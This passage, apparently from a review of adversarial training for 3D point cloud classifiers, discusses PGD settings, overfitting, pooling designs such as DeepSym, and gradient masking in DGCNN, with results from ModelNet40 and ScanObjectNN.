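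When the budget limits how many points can change, projection keeps the largest shifts up to that limit and returns every other point to its original position. The saliency attack that Liu and colleagues tested in 2019 avoids this step by choosing one point at a time.

Attacks on images must also clip each pixel to its valid range and, for an ordinary 8-bit image, round it. Point cloud coordinates are continuous and need neither correction, so an attack may move a coordinate from 0.98 to 1.03, outside the cube that held the clean object. The step size α can also take any value, which Sun, Cao and colleagues give as the reason for their choice.

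### One step by hand

Take the point (0.20, −0.40, 0.10), a gradient of (0.9, −0.1, 0.4) and a step size of 0.01.

The sign rule replaces the gradient with (1, −1, 1) and moves the point to (0.21, −0.41, 0.11). All three coordinates change by the same amount, although the loss is nine times as sensitive to the first as to the second.

Per-point L2 normalisation divides the gradient by its length (√0.98 ≈ 0.99), which gives (0.909, −0.101, 0.404). The point moves to about (0.2091, −0.4010, 0.1040), mostly along the first axis.

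The sign step covers a distance of 0.0173, compared with 0.01 for the normalised step, and points about 35 degrees away from the gradient. To a first approximation, it raises the loss by 0.014, compared with 0.0099, so it gains more in total but less per unit of distance. An L∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, which makes the sign step the best first-order choice. Under a per-point L2 budget, the sign step wastes part of the allowed distance.

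A gradient of (0.1, −0.9, 0.4) would produce the same sign step, because the sign rule ignores magnitudes and so limits a single step to eight diagonals. A second step can move the point off the first diagonal. If the gradient's second component turned positive at that step, the point would move to (0.22, −0.40, 0.12).

With max pooling, a point that supplies no maximum has a gradient of zero. The sign rule leaves such a point where it is, but L2 normalisation would divide by zero, so the code must skip the point or add a tiny constant to the divisor. The random start still moves these points, and a moved point may then supply a maximum and get a nonzero gradient.

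### The number of steps and the cost of training

Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does the weight update. Per object, each epoch therefore takes one forward-backward pass in standard training, eight in PGD-7 training and 21 in PGD-20 training. Over 250 epochs on ModelNet40's 9,843 training objects, the totals are about 2.5 million for standard training, 20 million for PGD-7 and 52 million for PGD-20.

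In 2020, Sun, Koenig and colleagues trained with PGD-7 by default and also tried PGD-1 and PGD-20. More steps find more harmful perturbations, but their results suggest that the network limits how much training on them helps. On ModelNet40, moving from PGD-7 to PGD-20 raised the robust accuracy of PointNet from 16.1% to 18.5% with max pooling, and from 33.6% to 47.0% with a learned pooling operation. All four figures come from PGD-200 tests at an L∞ budget of 0.05.

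Few researchers report training times. Sun, Cao and colleagues used one to four NVIDIA V100 graphics processors but do not say how long training took. Alonso and colleagues give only relative times in their 2026 paper. Their method, which does not use adversarial examples, took 2 to 2.5 times as long as standard training and about half as long as PGD-20 adversarial training, so PGD-20 took roughly four to five times as long as standard training.

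That is far less than expected from the number of passes. Alonso and colleagues also compute a loss on the clean objects, so their PGD-20 training needs 22 passes per object. Data loading and other work that doesn't grow with the number of attack steps could explain part of the difference, but the cause is unclear without absolute times.

Point cloud networks are small, so each pass takes little compute. The PointNet in the 2020 study had about 815,000 trainable weights, compared with 23 million in ResNet-50, a common image classifier.

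*PointCAT* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) replaces the gradient steps with a second network that generates the perturbation, which is then restricted to an L2 ball. This noise generator learns to push an object's features away from those of the clean object and from the centre of its class. The generator and the classifier start untrained and improve together, so the perturbations become harder to withstand as training goes on. Huang and colleagues argue that a learned attacker produces more varied perturbations than a fixed procedure such as PGD. However, the method adds computation, because every batch also requires several updates to the generator and to the estimated class centres.

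### Step size and random start

Sun, Koenig and colleagues tied the step size to the number of steps:

$$\alpha=\begin{cases}\varepsilon/k, & k<10\\ \varepsilon/10, & k\ge 10\end{cases}$$

The step-size rule was meant to let the attack reach the edge of the budget. With fewer than ten steps, it lets each coordinate move a total of ε, which is enough from the clean position but not always from a random start. If a coordinate starts on the opposite side of its original value from the harmful edge, it has to move more than ε and can't reach that edge, even if the gradient points the same way at every step. Sun, Cao and colleagues later used a larger fixed step of 0.01 with PGD-7.

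The table shows the consequences for an L∞ budget of 0.05. The values in the last column hold for a uniform random start and a gradient whose sign never changes.

| Setting | Step size | Total travel | Coordinates that can reach the harmful edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1, 2020 rule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| PGD-7, 2020 rule | 0.0071 | 0.05 | 50% |
| PGD-7, 2021 setting | 0.01 | 0.07 | 70% |
| PGD-20, 2020 rule | 0.005 | 0.10 | 100% |
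| PGD-200, used for testing in both studies | 0.005 | 1.00 | 100% |

The 2020 rule makes PGD-7 a weaker training attack than it needs to be, and a larger step would require no extra compute. Neither study isolates the effect of step size on robust accuracy.

Researchers also disagree about the random start. Li and colleagues omitted it in 2022, arguing that random displacement often causes misclassification before the first gradient step, so the attack gains less information than it would by starting from the clean cloud. This objection probably matters most early in training. Sun, Cao and colleagues found that uniform noise barely lowered the accuracy of their adversarially trained models, so a random start would seldom fool an already fairly robust network. Experience with one-step training on images, described below, also favours a random start.

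### Adversarial loss or mixed loss

In the min-max objective, only perturbed objects contribute to the loss. Both studies led by Sun follow it. Mixed-loss training adds the clean objects:

$$L_{\text{mixed}}=\tfrac12\,L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Liu and colleagues used this formula in 2019, as did Alonso and colleagues in 2026. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* defines adversarial training as using both clean and adversarial clouds, which excludes the two Sun studies. Two papers can therefore both report results for "adversarial training" when one gives the perturbed objects all of the weight and the other gives them half.

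The mixed loss combines the loss on clean objects with the worst-case loss. Minimising it can leave the loss on perturbed objects somewhat higher if the loss on clean ones falls by more, so researchers use it to protect clean accuracy. It adds one pass per object, which increases the number of passes by 50% for PGD-1 but only about 5% for PGD-20.

Li and colleagues vary the mixture of training objects during training. For each batch, their program creates one set of objects with shifted points and another with dropped points, and measures the network's accuracy on both. If the lower accuracy exceeds a fixed fraction of the average clean accuracy in that epoch, it trains on clean objects and on blends of two objects with blended labels. Otherwise it trains on the clean objects and both adversarial sets. They halve the number of steps in each attack to compensate for running two.

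### Learning rate and rotation

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and most training schedules lower it over time. Sun, Cao and colleagues found that adversarial training worked better with a few sharp drops than with the gradual schedules that PointNet, DGCNN and PCT normally use. They divided the rate by ten at epochs 100, 150 and 200.

With this schedule and some changes to the networks, robust accuracy on ModelNet40 rose from 33.6% to 37.9% for PointNet, from 58.7% to 62.0% for DGCNN and from 44.2% to 49.1% for PCT, under PGD-200 at an L∞ budget of 0.05. Of the changes described, only the schedule applies to DGCNN, so DGCNN's gain of 3.3 percentage points is the best available estimate of the schedule's effect.

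Alonso and colleagues instead multiply the learning rate by 0.7 every 20 epochs for 100 epochs, so it ends at about a quarter of its initial value. For each network, they picked the initial rate that gave the highest accuracy after standard training and reused it for adversarial training. This keeps the settings equal, but it may put adversarial training at a disadvantage, because the best rate for clean objects may not be the best for perturbed ones.

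Rotation augmentation is another easily overlooked setting. The original PointNet code randomly rotates training objects so that the classifier learns to recognise them in different orientations. When Sun, Koenig and colleagues removed this augmentation and trained with PGD-7, robust accuracy rose for the pooling operations they compared. They attribute the rise to an easier task, since the network no longer has to handle both rotations and adversarial shifts.

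Training without rotated objects gives the higher robust accuracy, but the network may fail when an object faces another way. Sun, Koenig and colleagues state that they were not considering robustness to rotation. Leaving out rotation makes sense for measuring Lp robustness on a dataset of aligned objects, but less so for a robot that sees chairs from every side. Robust accuracies from training with and without rotation are not directly comparable, even if the norm, budget and attack are identical.

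### The first experiment

In 2019, Liu and colleagues ran the first adversarial training experiment on point clouds. They trained PointNet on 16 visually distinct classes of ModelNet40, such as airplanes, cups and pianos. At every iteration, they used a single gradient step without a random start to produce a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 over the whole cloud, then trained the network on the mixed loss.

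The evaluation used seven attacks and included only objects that the network had classified correctly before any attack. The undefended PointNet classified about 96% of clean objects correctly. The table gives the share of tested objects that each network misclassified.

| Test | Undefended | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Whole-cloud L2, one step | 39.8% | 7.3% |
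| Whole-cloud L2, ten steps | 74.2% | 37.1% |
| Whole-cloud L2, ten steps, large shifts clipped | 45.2% | 32.6% |
| Whole-cloud L2, ten steps, points kept on the surface | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Per-point L2, one step | 14.1% | 7.9% |
| Per-point L2, ten steps | 64.5% | 59.1% |
| Saliency attack on up to ten points | 40.9% | 9.0% |

The whole-cloud attacks had an ε of 1 and the per-point attacks an ε of 0.05.

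Adversarial training removed about four fifths of the errors caused by the attack used in training, half of those caused by the ten-step version of that attack, and only a twelfth of those caused by the ten-step per-point attack. Liu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training doesn't transfer well to perturbations with a different distribution.

This failure occurred even though, on PointNet, the ten-step per-point attack's perturbations had an average whole-cloud length of 0.7, well within the training budget of 1. The one-step training attack did not produce perturbations of this kind. It concentrated its shifts on the points with the largest gradients, whereas the per-point attack spread them more evenly. The saliency results fit this explanation. Like the training attack, the saliency attack moves a few points a long way, and training helped greatly against it even though its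 perturbations exceeded the budget.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether perturbations transferred between networks. About 12% of the perturbations that fooled the undefended PointNet also fooled the adversarially trained one, for both one-step and ten-step whole-cloud attacks. Of the perturbations that fooled the trained network, 62.0% of the one-step ones and 36.0% of the ten-step ones also fooled the undefended network. The 62.0% figure is based on fewer than 100 examples because few one-step attacks succeeded against the trained network.

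### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

One-step training needs only two passes per object, and on images it can work almost as well as PGD training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong and Rice (2020) combined FGSM with a random start and other ways to speed up training. Training took six minutes on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, and 12 hours on the much larger ImageNet. An earlier fast method took 10 and 50 hours, respectively, to reach the same robust accuracy.

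One-step training can also fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) documents a typical case on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Around epoch 13, accuracy against PGD-10 dropped abruptly while accuracy against FGSM, the training attack, jumped, so monitoring FGSM alone would have shown an improvement.

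Large steps can trigger the collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that increasing the step size made the training attack stronger and the network more robust up to a point, beyond which accuracy against PGD fell to nearly zero. With a budget of 12/255, this happened at step sizes of 15/255 and 18/255 when the researchers trained on images with large gradients, but not when they trained on images with small gradients.

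*Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds noise and matches or exceeds earlier one-step methods with a third of the computation. However, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that N-FGSM collapses at larger perturbation budgets.

No one appears to have studied catastrophic overfitting on point clouds under Lp budgets. The nearest work, *ART-Point* (Wang, Yang and Tao, 2022), shares adversarial rotations among training objects to keep the classifier from overfitting to those rotations. A few experiments with other aims provide indirect evidence.

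The most reassuring result comes from PGD-1 training on ModelNet10 by Sun, Koenig and colleagues. Under PGD-200 at an L∞ budget of 0.05, PointNet had a robust accuracy of 27.3% with max pooling and 45.2% with learned pooling. A complete collapse would have left both near zero. The result covers only one dataset and one budget, and it doesn't show how accuracy changed during training.

In *Defense-PointNet*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained PointNet on alternating clean and one-step adversarial batches from 16 categories of ShapeNet, a collection of CAD models, and tested it with the same one-step attack. The network correctly classified 94.92% of the perturbed objects but only 93.04% of the clean ones. A true worst-case attack cannot raise accuracy, because it could always leave the object unchanged. The training attack had evidently stopped producing harmful perturbations, which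 also happens in catastrophic overfitting. Only an attack with more steps could have shown whether the network had become robust or had merely learned to defeat a weak attack.

Accuracy can differ greatly between attacks. On ModelNet40 with an L∞ budget of 0.05, Sun, Koenig and colleagues' adversarially trained PointNet with max pooling scored 72.8% under FGSM and 16.1% under PGD-200. The size of the attack in *Defense-PointNet* is also unclear, because the printed formula multiplies the raw gradient by 0.1 without taking its sign or normalising it, so 0.1 doesn't limit how far a point can move.

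Anyone who uses one-step adversarial training on point clouds should therefore run a multi-step attack on a small sample every few epochs. If accuracy under the multi-step attack drops suddenly, or accuracy under the one-step attack rises above clean accuracy, that is a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a slower problem called robust overfitting, in which accuracy on perturbed training objects keeps rising while accuracy on perturbed test objects falls. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that robust test error on CIFAR-10 reached its minimum soon after the first drop in the learning rate and then increased. Early stopping, which keeps the best version of the network instead of the last, cut the robust error from 31.1% to 28.4% in one test with an L2 budget of 128/255. According to the paper, early stopping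 alone could match nearly all the gains reported for newer algorithms over PGD training.

More data also lets the network keep improving for longer. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), training on CIFAR-10 alone produced the best network around epoch 86 of 400. With 20 million generated images added, the best network came at the end of training.

There also seems to be no dedicated study of robust overfitting on point clouds, although there are good reasons to expect it to occur. ModelNet40 has only about a fifth as many training objects as CIFAR-10 has training images. Sampling new points from the same CAD models varies the clouds but adds no new shapes. Sun, Cao and colleagues also train for 150 epochs after first cutting the learning rate tenfold, which is when robust overfitting appears on images.

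Overfitting late in adversarial training, if it occurs, could distort comparisons between methods. Alonso and colleagues evaluate every network at epoch 100, with no early stopping, so an adversarially trained network that peaked at epoch 60 would look worse than it should beside one trained with a method that doesn't overfit in this way.

Early stopping requires a validation set for choosing the best checkpoint. ModelNet40's usual split has only training and test objects, and Sun, Koenig and colleagues call the test objects a validation set. Choosing a checkpoint by its robust accuracy on the test objects and then reporting that accuracy would inflate the result, so the validation objects should be held out from the training set.

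## Choosing and adapting the network

The same training loop produces very different robustness in different networks. In the 2021 experiments by Sun, Cao and colleagues, the clean accuracies of PointNet, PCT and DGCNN were within three percentage points of each other, but DGCNN's robust accuracy under PGD-200 on ModelNet40, at an L∞ budget of 0.05, was about 24 points higher than PointNet's. Research on these differences has concentrated on the symmetric pooling and the layers that combine each point with its neighbours.

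### How pooling passes gradients back

Adversarial training uses gradients to move the points and to update the weights, and both kinds pass through the pooling layer. Image networks usually max-pool over small windows, such as 2×2 pixels, whereas point cloud networks max-pool over the whole object, so each maximum comes from about a thousand values instead of four.

Max pooling sends a feature's entire gradient back to the one point, out of 1,024, that supplied the largest value. Different features can select different points, so the network still learns from more than one point per object, but it discards most of what it computes. Sun, Koenig and colleagues argue that this loss of information, together with abrupt switches in which point is selected, undermines adversarial training.

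Sum pooling gives every point the same weight and the same share of the gradient. This makes training smoother, but the pooling layer cannot give informative points more weight, and perturbing the whole cloud shifts the sum directly. The network then has trouble distinguishing even clean objects.

Median pooling keeps the middle value of each feature, so a few outliers barely change its output, but it also slows down the inner attack. When Sun, Koenig and colleagues ran PGD on networks with each kind of pooling, the attack took many more steps to raise the loss with median pooling. A seven-step attack therefore stops well short of the worst case, and the network trains on perturbations that are too weak.

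They compared these three operations with six learned ones, explained below, on a PointNet without T-Nets or dropout. The table gives the ModelNet40 results for models trained with PGD-7 and tested with PGD-200, both at an L∞ budget of 0.05.

| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 80.5% | 16.1% | 0.82 million |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% | 0.82 million |
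| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% | 0.82 million |
| Attention (ATT) | 73.5% | 22.1% | 1.34 million |
| Gated attention (ATT-GATE) | 75.1% | 23.2% | 1.87 million |
| Multi-head attention (PMA) | 73.9% | 25.4% | 0.65 million |
| Sorting (FSPool) | 82.8% | 29.8% | 1.86 million |
| Sorting (SoftPool) | 79.8% | 30.1% | 0.36 million |
| Sorting (DeepSym) | 82.7% | 33.6% | 1.41 million |

Median pooling had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy, 7.5%, but it scored 77.6% against one-step FGSM at the same budget, the best of all nine. Its true robust accuracy may be even lower, because in a test of networks trained with PGD-20, accuracy with median pooling was still falling after 1,000 attack steps, while the others had mostly levelled off by 200.

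### Attention and sorting

Attention-based pooling computes a score for each point, converts the scores into weights aᵢ that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the points' feature vectors fᵢ:

$$g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i f_i$$

In this basic form, all features of a point share one weight. A point on a chair's leg may matter a lot for one feature and not at all for another, but the pooling gives it the same weight for both. Sun, Koenig and colleagues think this restriction is why the attention methods performed much like sum pooling.

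Sorting-based pooling handles each feature separately. FSPool sorts the n values of feature j from largest to smallest and multiplies them by learned weights, one for each rank:

$$g_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_{ij}\tilde F_{ij}$$

Here F̃ᵢⱼ is the i-th largest value of feature j. SoftPool instead ranks whole points by one feature at a time, keeps the top 32, and applies a convolution to them. Because both methods sort, the order of the rows in the input file makes no difference.

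Sorting the values of a single feature is also more stable than sorting points in space. If no value changes by more than 0.01, no entry of the sorted list does either.

### Max and sorted pooling on four points

Suppose an object has four points, and one feature has the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 at those points. Max pooling gives 0.9. If sorted pooling weights the four ranks by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it gives 0.36 + 0.21 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.70.

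| Point | Feature value | Gradient with max pooling | Gradient with sorted pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

With max pooling, only A takes part in the update. With sorted pooling, all four points do, and to different degrees.

Now suppose an attacker moves D so that its feature value rises from 0.1 to 1.9. The maximum rises by 1.0, from 0.9 to 1.9. The sorted list becomes 1.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, and the pooled value rises by 0.53, to 1.23. Training could reduce the effect further by giving the top rank a smaller weight.

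Sorting does not help against some perturbations. If the attacker raises all four values by 0.1, both results rise by 0.1, because the weights add up to 1. An L∞ budget lets every point move at once, so the benefit of sorting there probably comes less from resisting outliers than from giving the network more to learn from during training.

Sorted pooling also keeps information that max pooling loses. A second object with the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has the same maximum as the first, but its sorted result is 0.42.

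### DeepSym

DeepSym, which Sun, Koenig and colleagues designed on the basis of these results, puts a small network after the sorting step:

1. Multiply each point's feature vector by a learned square matrix. The preceding activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, which leaves many tied values and makes the sorted order unstable. The matrix spreads the values out again.
2. Sort the values of each feature over all points, from largest to smallest.
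3. Pass each sorted list through a network with layers of 512, 128, 32, 8 and 1 units. The single output is the pooled value of that feature.
4. Send the pooled values to the classifier's final layers, as usual.

All features share the small network in step 3, so adding features requires few extra weights. With suitable weights, DeepSym can reproduce max or sum pooling exactly. For clouds with a different number of points, it interpolates the sorted list to the small network's input length.

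DeepSym pooling raised PointNet's robust accuracy from 16.1% to 33.6% and its clean accuracy by two points. With PGD-20 training and PGD-200 testing on ModelNet40, both at an L∞ budget of 0.05, DeepSym reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 40.5% for SoftPool and 18.5% for max pooling.

Extra capacity doesn't explain the advantage of sorting. FSPool and gated attention have almost the same number of weights, yet FSPool's robust accuracy was 6.6 points higher. SoftPool, which has the fewest weights, did even better.

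The gain was smaller on other networks. DeepSets subtracts each feature's maximum over the cloud from every point's value before the next layer, and DSS is a more general version of this. Under the PGD-7 protocol used for the table, replacing max pooling with DeepSym raised robust accuracy from 21.8% to 26.9% on DeepSets and from 21.5% to 31.4% on DSS. DSS normally uses sum pooling, which gave 25.3%, so the gain over its usual design was 6.1 points. On the scanned objects of ScanObjectNN, with PGD-1 training and PGD-200 testing at an L∞ budget of 0.05, DeepSym raised PointNet's robust accuracy from 16.8% to 22.8%.

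DeepSym increased the time to classify an object from 2.2 to 3.1 milliseconds and doubled memory use to about two gigabytes for a batch of eight. Both increases are modest compared with the resources that adversarial training itself requires.

A later result makes the comparison with max pooling harder to interpret. In 2021, Sun, Cao and colleagues measured 33.6% for a PointNet in its default design, the same figure DeepSym had reached a year earlier. Both studies used the same dataset, norm, budget and numbers of attack steps in training and testing. The later study used a larger step size in the training attack and based its augmentation on DGCNN's, which jitters and shifts objects, whereas the 2020 baseline rotated them at random. These training details seem to matter about as much as the pooling. The changes that Sun, Cao and colleagues describe don't include DeepSym, so it is unclear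 whether its gain would add to theirs.

### Removing T-Nets and replacing farthest point sampling

Some components that help on clean data, such as PointNet's T-Nets, make adversarial training unstable. Each T-Net predicts a matrix from the whole cloud and multiplies every point, or every point's features, by it. A perturbation that changes one entry of a coordinate matrix by 0.05 can move a point at the edge of the object by 0.05, on top of the attacker's direct shift, and the changed matrix applies to the entire object at once. Sun, Cao and colleagues removed both T-Nets.

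PCT has a different problem because it normally chooses the centres of its local groups by farthest point sampling. If two points are almost equally far from the centres already chosen, a tiny shift decides which one comes next, and that choice affects all later ones. The perturbed cloud can therefore produce different groups at every attack step. Sun, Cao and colleagues replaced the sampling with EdgeConv, DGCNN's operation on nearest neighbours, applied at every point, and left the attention layers unchanged.

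All three networks also used the learning-rate schedule with sharp drops. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 before and after these changes, with PGD-7 training and PGD-200 testing at an L∞ budget of 0.05.

| Network | Changes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | T-Nets removed, new schedule | 87.1% → 87.7% | 33.6% → 37.9% |
| DGCNN | New schedule | 90.6% → 90.6% | 58.7% → 62.0% |
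| PCT | Sampling replaced, new schedule | 88.4% → 89.7% | 44.2% → 49.1% |

If the schedule adds 3.3 points on every network, as it did on DGCNN, then removing the T-Nets added about 1.0 point and replacing the sampling added about 1.6. These are rough estimates, because the published results don't separate the effects.

In *PointDP*, Sun, Nie and colleagues state that adversarial training cannot fit PointNet++ or the newer CurveNet, because it either fails to converge when the random seed for sampling changes or overfits to a single seed. This claim seems too strong, because in their 2026 experiments Alonso and colleagues trained both networks with PGD-20 under an L2 budget of 0.05, and both became more accurate under attack. That budget was probably much tighter than an L∞ budget of 0.05, however, so sampling may still cause trouble when points can move further.

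### Why DGCNN leads

DGCNN's lead over PointNet and PCT is largest on ModelNet40, but it also appears on other data. After adversarial training with the adapted setup, and under the same PGD-200 attack at an L∞ budget of 0.05, Sun, Cao and colleagues measured these robust accuracies:

| Dataset | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 37.9% | 62.0% | 49.1% |
| ModelNet10 | 79.7% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
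| ScanObjectNN | 23.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |

DGCNN also came first in part segmentation, where the network labels the part each point belongs to, such as a seat or a leg. Under attack, the average overlap between predicted and true parts was 69.5% for DGCNN, 67.8% for PCT and 62.7% for PointNet.

Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute DGCNN's lead to how it combines points. Its EdgeConv layers compute a point's features from its nearest neighbours, so a shifted point at first affects only its surroundings. In PCT, attention lets each point influence the features of every other point, which gives a perturbation more ways to affect the output. Consistent with this explanation, the adapted PCT still trails DGCNN even though it also uses EdgeConv before its attention layers.

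The limit on spreading is weak. With 20 neighbours per point, one shifted point affects about 20 others in the first layer. Those can affect up to 400 in the second layer, and by the third the change can reach the whole cloud. Many changes disappear because EdgeConv keeps only the maximum over each neighbourhood, but this is not guaranteed.

Limited spreading cannot explain why DGCNN beats PointNet, either. An adapted PointNet processes every point alone before the pooling layer, so a shift doesn't spread at all. PointNet more likely does worse because it has no information about whether a point fits the surface around it. DGCNN's EdgeConv layers take the differences between a point and its neighbours as input, so they can learn to discount a point that sticks out from a smooth surface. Similarly, Sun, Cao and colleagues say that local features of a sparse cloud describe the object's smoothness.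 They also found that pre-training on a task about local pieces of the object helped more than pre-training on tasks about its overall shape.

Li and colleagues make the opposite case for PointNet in their 2022 paper, arguing that features computed from individual points avoid a build-up of noise. When they added random noise to clean clouds, the difference between clean and noisy features grew from the first layer to the third.

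In tests on ModelNet40, whether PointNet or DGCNN was more robust depended on the training. The attack was a C&W-style search that shifts points in ten rounds of 100 steps, without a hard budget. After standard training, PointNet was 55.6% accurate under this attack, compared with 46.1% for DGCNN. After adversarial training with 20 steps at an L∞ budget of 0.02, DGCNN led by 90.0% to 85.4%. DGCNN's use of local neighbourhoods thus appears to become an advantage only through adversarial training.

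Smoothing neighbourhoods more did not clearly help. Li and colleagues' network CCN adds a module to DGCNN that averages the coordinates of nearby points. After the same adversarial training, CCN scored 88.8% under the shifting attack, slightly below the ordinary DGCNN, but it did better against added points.

### Whether neighbour search masks gradients

DGCNN's high scores could also come from gradient masking. The network finds a point's nearest neighbours by ranking distances and keeping the smallest. The gradient passes through the features of the selected neighbours, but not through the selection itself.

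Suppose a point's 20th neighbour is at a distance of 0.100 and the next point is at 0.101. Moving that next point 0.002 closer makes it replace the 20th neighbour, and the features computed from the neighbourhood can jump. The gradient before the swap doesn't reflect this jump, so an attack that follows gradients may miss perturbations that work by rearranging neighbourhoods. The sorting in DeepSym doesn't make the output jump, because two values are equal at the moment they swap ranks.

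In 2020, Sun, Koenig and colleagues left PointNet++ and DGCNN out of their study because they expected nearest-neighbour layers to make adversarial training ineffective. Two years later, Sun, Nie and colleagues tested this expectation with SPSA and Nattack, two black-box attacks that use only the network's outputs. SPSA estimates a gradient from how the output changes under small random shifts to the input, so it can capture effects that the exact gradient omits. The table gives their results for adversarially trained networks on ModelNet40, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and 200 attack steps.

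| Network | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack (gradient-based) | SPSA (black-box) | Nattack (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.8% | 52.1% | 40.5% | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| DGCNN | 90.6% | 67.4% | 56.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| PCT | 89.7% | 51.3% | 47.2% | 11.4% | 6.5% |

The PGD figures equal those of the best pre-trained networks from 2021, so they probably don't come from the models in the adaptation table above.

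An attack with full access to the gradients should do at least as well as one that has to estimate them. This holds for PointNet, and it held for the PointNet with DeepSym in the 2020 study, which kept 72.4% accuracy under SPSA with 2,000 queries but only 33.6% under PGD-200, on ModelNet40 at an L∞ budget of 0.05. On DGCNN and PCT, however, the black-box attacks do better than the gradient-based ones. Since the black-box attacks obey the same budget, each of their successes is a valid adversarial example, so DGCNN's true robust accuracy in this test is at most 5.4%. PointNet has the highest accuracy of these networks when each is measured under the attack that is strongest against it.

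Neighbour search can't be the only cause. PGD-200 breaks a DGCNN with standard training almost completely, so that network's gradients are useful to an attacker. If the black-box results are right, adversarial training must have made the gradients less useful. This is plausible, because any weights that defeat the training attack lower the min-max loss, and neighbour search gives a network an extra way to defeat it. This would also explain why DGCNN overtook PointNet only after adversarial training in Li and colleagues' tests.

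More recent work hasn't ruled out gradient masking. Alonso and colleagues' adversarially trained DGCNN kept 50.9% accuracy on ModelNet40 against perturbations crafted on other networks, compared with 42.6% under L∞ PGD-20. They don't state the budget of either attack, and they didn't test attacks like SPSA or Nattack. Transferred perturbations are usually weaker than direct ones, so this result is only mild evidence against masking.

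The local-feature explanation accounts for DGCNN's lead under PGD, but that lead may not reflect real robustness. Someone choosing a network for its robust accuracy should run a black-box attack on DGCNN before preferring it to PointNet.

### What carries over from images

Image researchers have found that smooth activation functions improve adversarial training. ReLU's gradient changes abruptly at zero, and a smooth replacement gives both the attack and the weight update better gradients. Sun, Koenig and colleagues draw on this work when they criticize max pooling for not being smooth. On point clouds, changing the pooling has been the main way to get smoother gradients.

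There is little evidence about smooth activations on point clouds. DeepSets uses ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, in its point layers, while DSS uses ReLU. With max pooling, DeepSets reached 21.8% robust accuracy and DSS reached 21.5% under PGD-200 on ModelNet40 at an L∞ budget of 0.05. The two networks differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the activation function matters less than the pooling.

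Larger networks also help on images. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs more capacity to fit adversarial examples than to fit clean images, and later work reported gains from depth. DeepSym applies this idea by using five layers where FSPool uses one, and it gained 3.8 points over FSPool on PointNet. But the table of pooling operations shows that adding weights without the right structure helps little. A direct comparison with images would require making PointNet or DGCNN wider or deeper while keeping everything else fixed, and none of these studies does that.

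The advice about features differs most between images and point clouds. In an image, local features mainly capture texture and global features capture shape, and networks that rely more on shape tend to be more robust. A point cloud of bare coordinates has no texture, so the network has to rely on shape, and local features describe the surface. Sun, Cao and colleagues conclude that learning local features well matters more for point clouds than for images. This conclusion is less secure than the one about pooling because of the doubts about DGCNN.

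### Newer networks

Alonso and colleagues give the most recent comparison that includes newer designs. CurveNet groups points along curves that it traces through the cloud, and PointMLP applies simple layers with shortcut connections to local groups of points. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 with 2,048 points under an L∞ PGD-20 attack, at an unstated budget. The adversarial training used PGD-20 with an L2 budget of 0.05 rather than the L∞ attack used for testing.

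| Network | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.1% | 11.4% | 21.6% |
| PointNet++ | 92.0% | 11.6% | 19.5% |
| DGCNN | 91.6% | 7.5% | 42.6% |
| CurveNet | 90.6% | 63.9% | 75.6% |
| PointMLP | 91.5% | 10.8% | 32.8% |

DGCNN gained the most from adversarial training, as the earlier studies suggest. PointNet++ also builds its features from local neighbourhoods, as DGCNN does, but it gained the least and finished below PointNet, so local processing is evidently not enough on its own.

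CurveNet's 63.9% after standard training is suspicious, because undefended networks normally collapse under L∞ PGD, as the other four did. When Sun, Nie and colleagues ran 200-step attacks at an L∞ budget of 0.05, undefended networks, including CurveNet, mostly fell to 0%. A smaller budget in the newer tests could explain part of the difference, but it would have protected PointMLP as well. CurveNet's gradients may be a poor guide for an attack with only 20 steps, as with median pooling. They are still of some use to an attacker, since a gradient-based attack that adds 100 points cut the same CurveNet to 0.4%. Until someone tests it with more steps and with black-box attacks, its 75.6% is weak evidence of a more robust design.

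Results on scanned objects are less encouraging. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, with the same training and attack, CurveNet kept 27.7% accuracy under attack, and none of the other four networks exceeded 6.3%.

Attacks transferred from another network avoid the problem of masked gradients but are weaker. In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) crafted eleven attacks on a PointNet and tested them on eight networks with ModelNet40. The attacks that shift points had an L∞ budget of 0.16, and the others added 100 points or removed 200. Without defenses, the networks with advanced grouping (CurveNet, GDANet and RPC) showed little advantage, although Ji and colleagues credit them with superior performance. Average accuracy over the eleven attacks was 69.7% for GDANet, 67.7% for CurveNet and 66.0% for RPC, compared with 67.9% for DGCNN.

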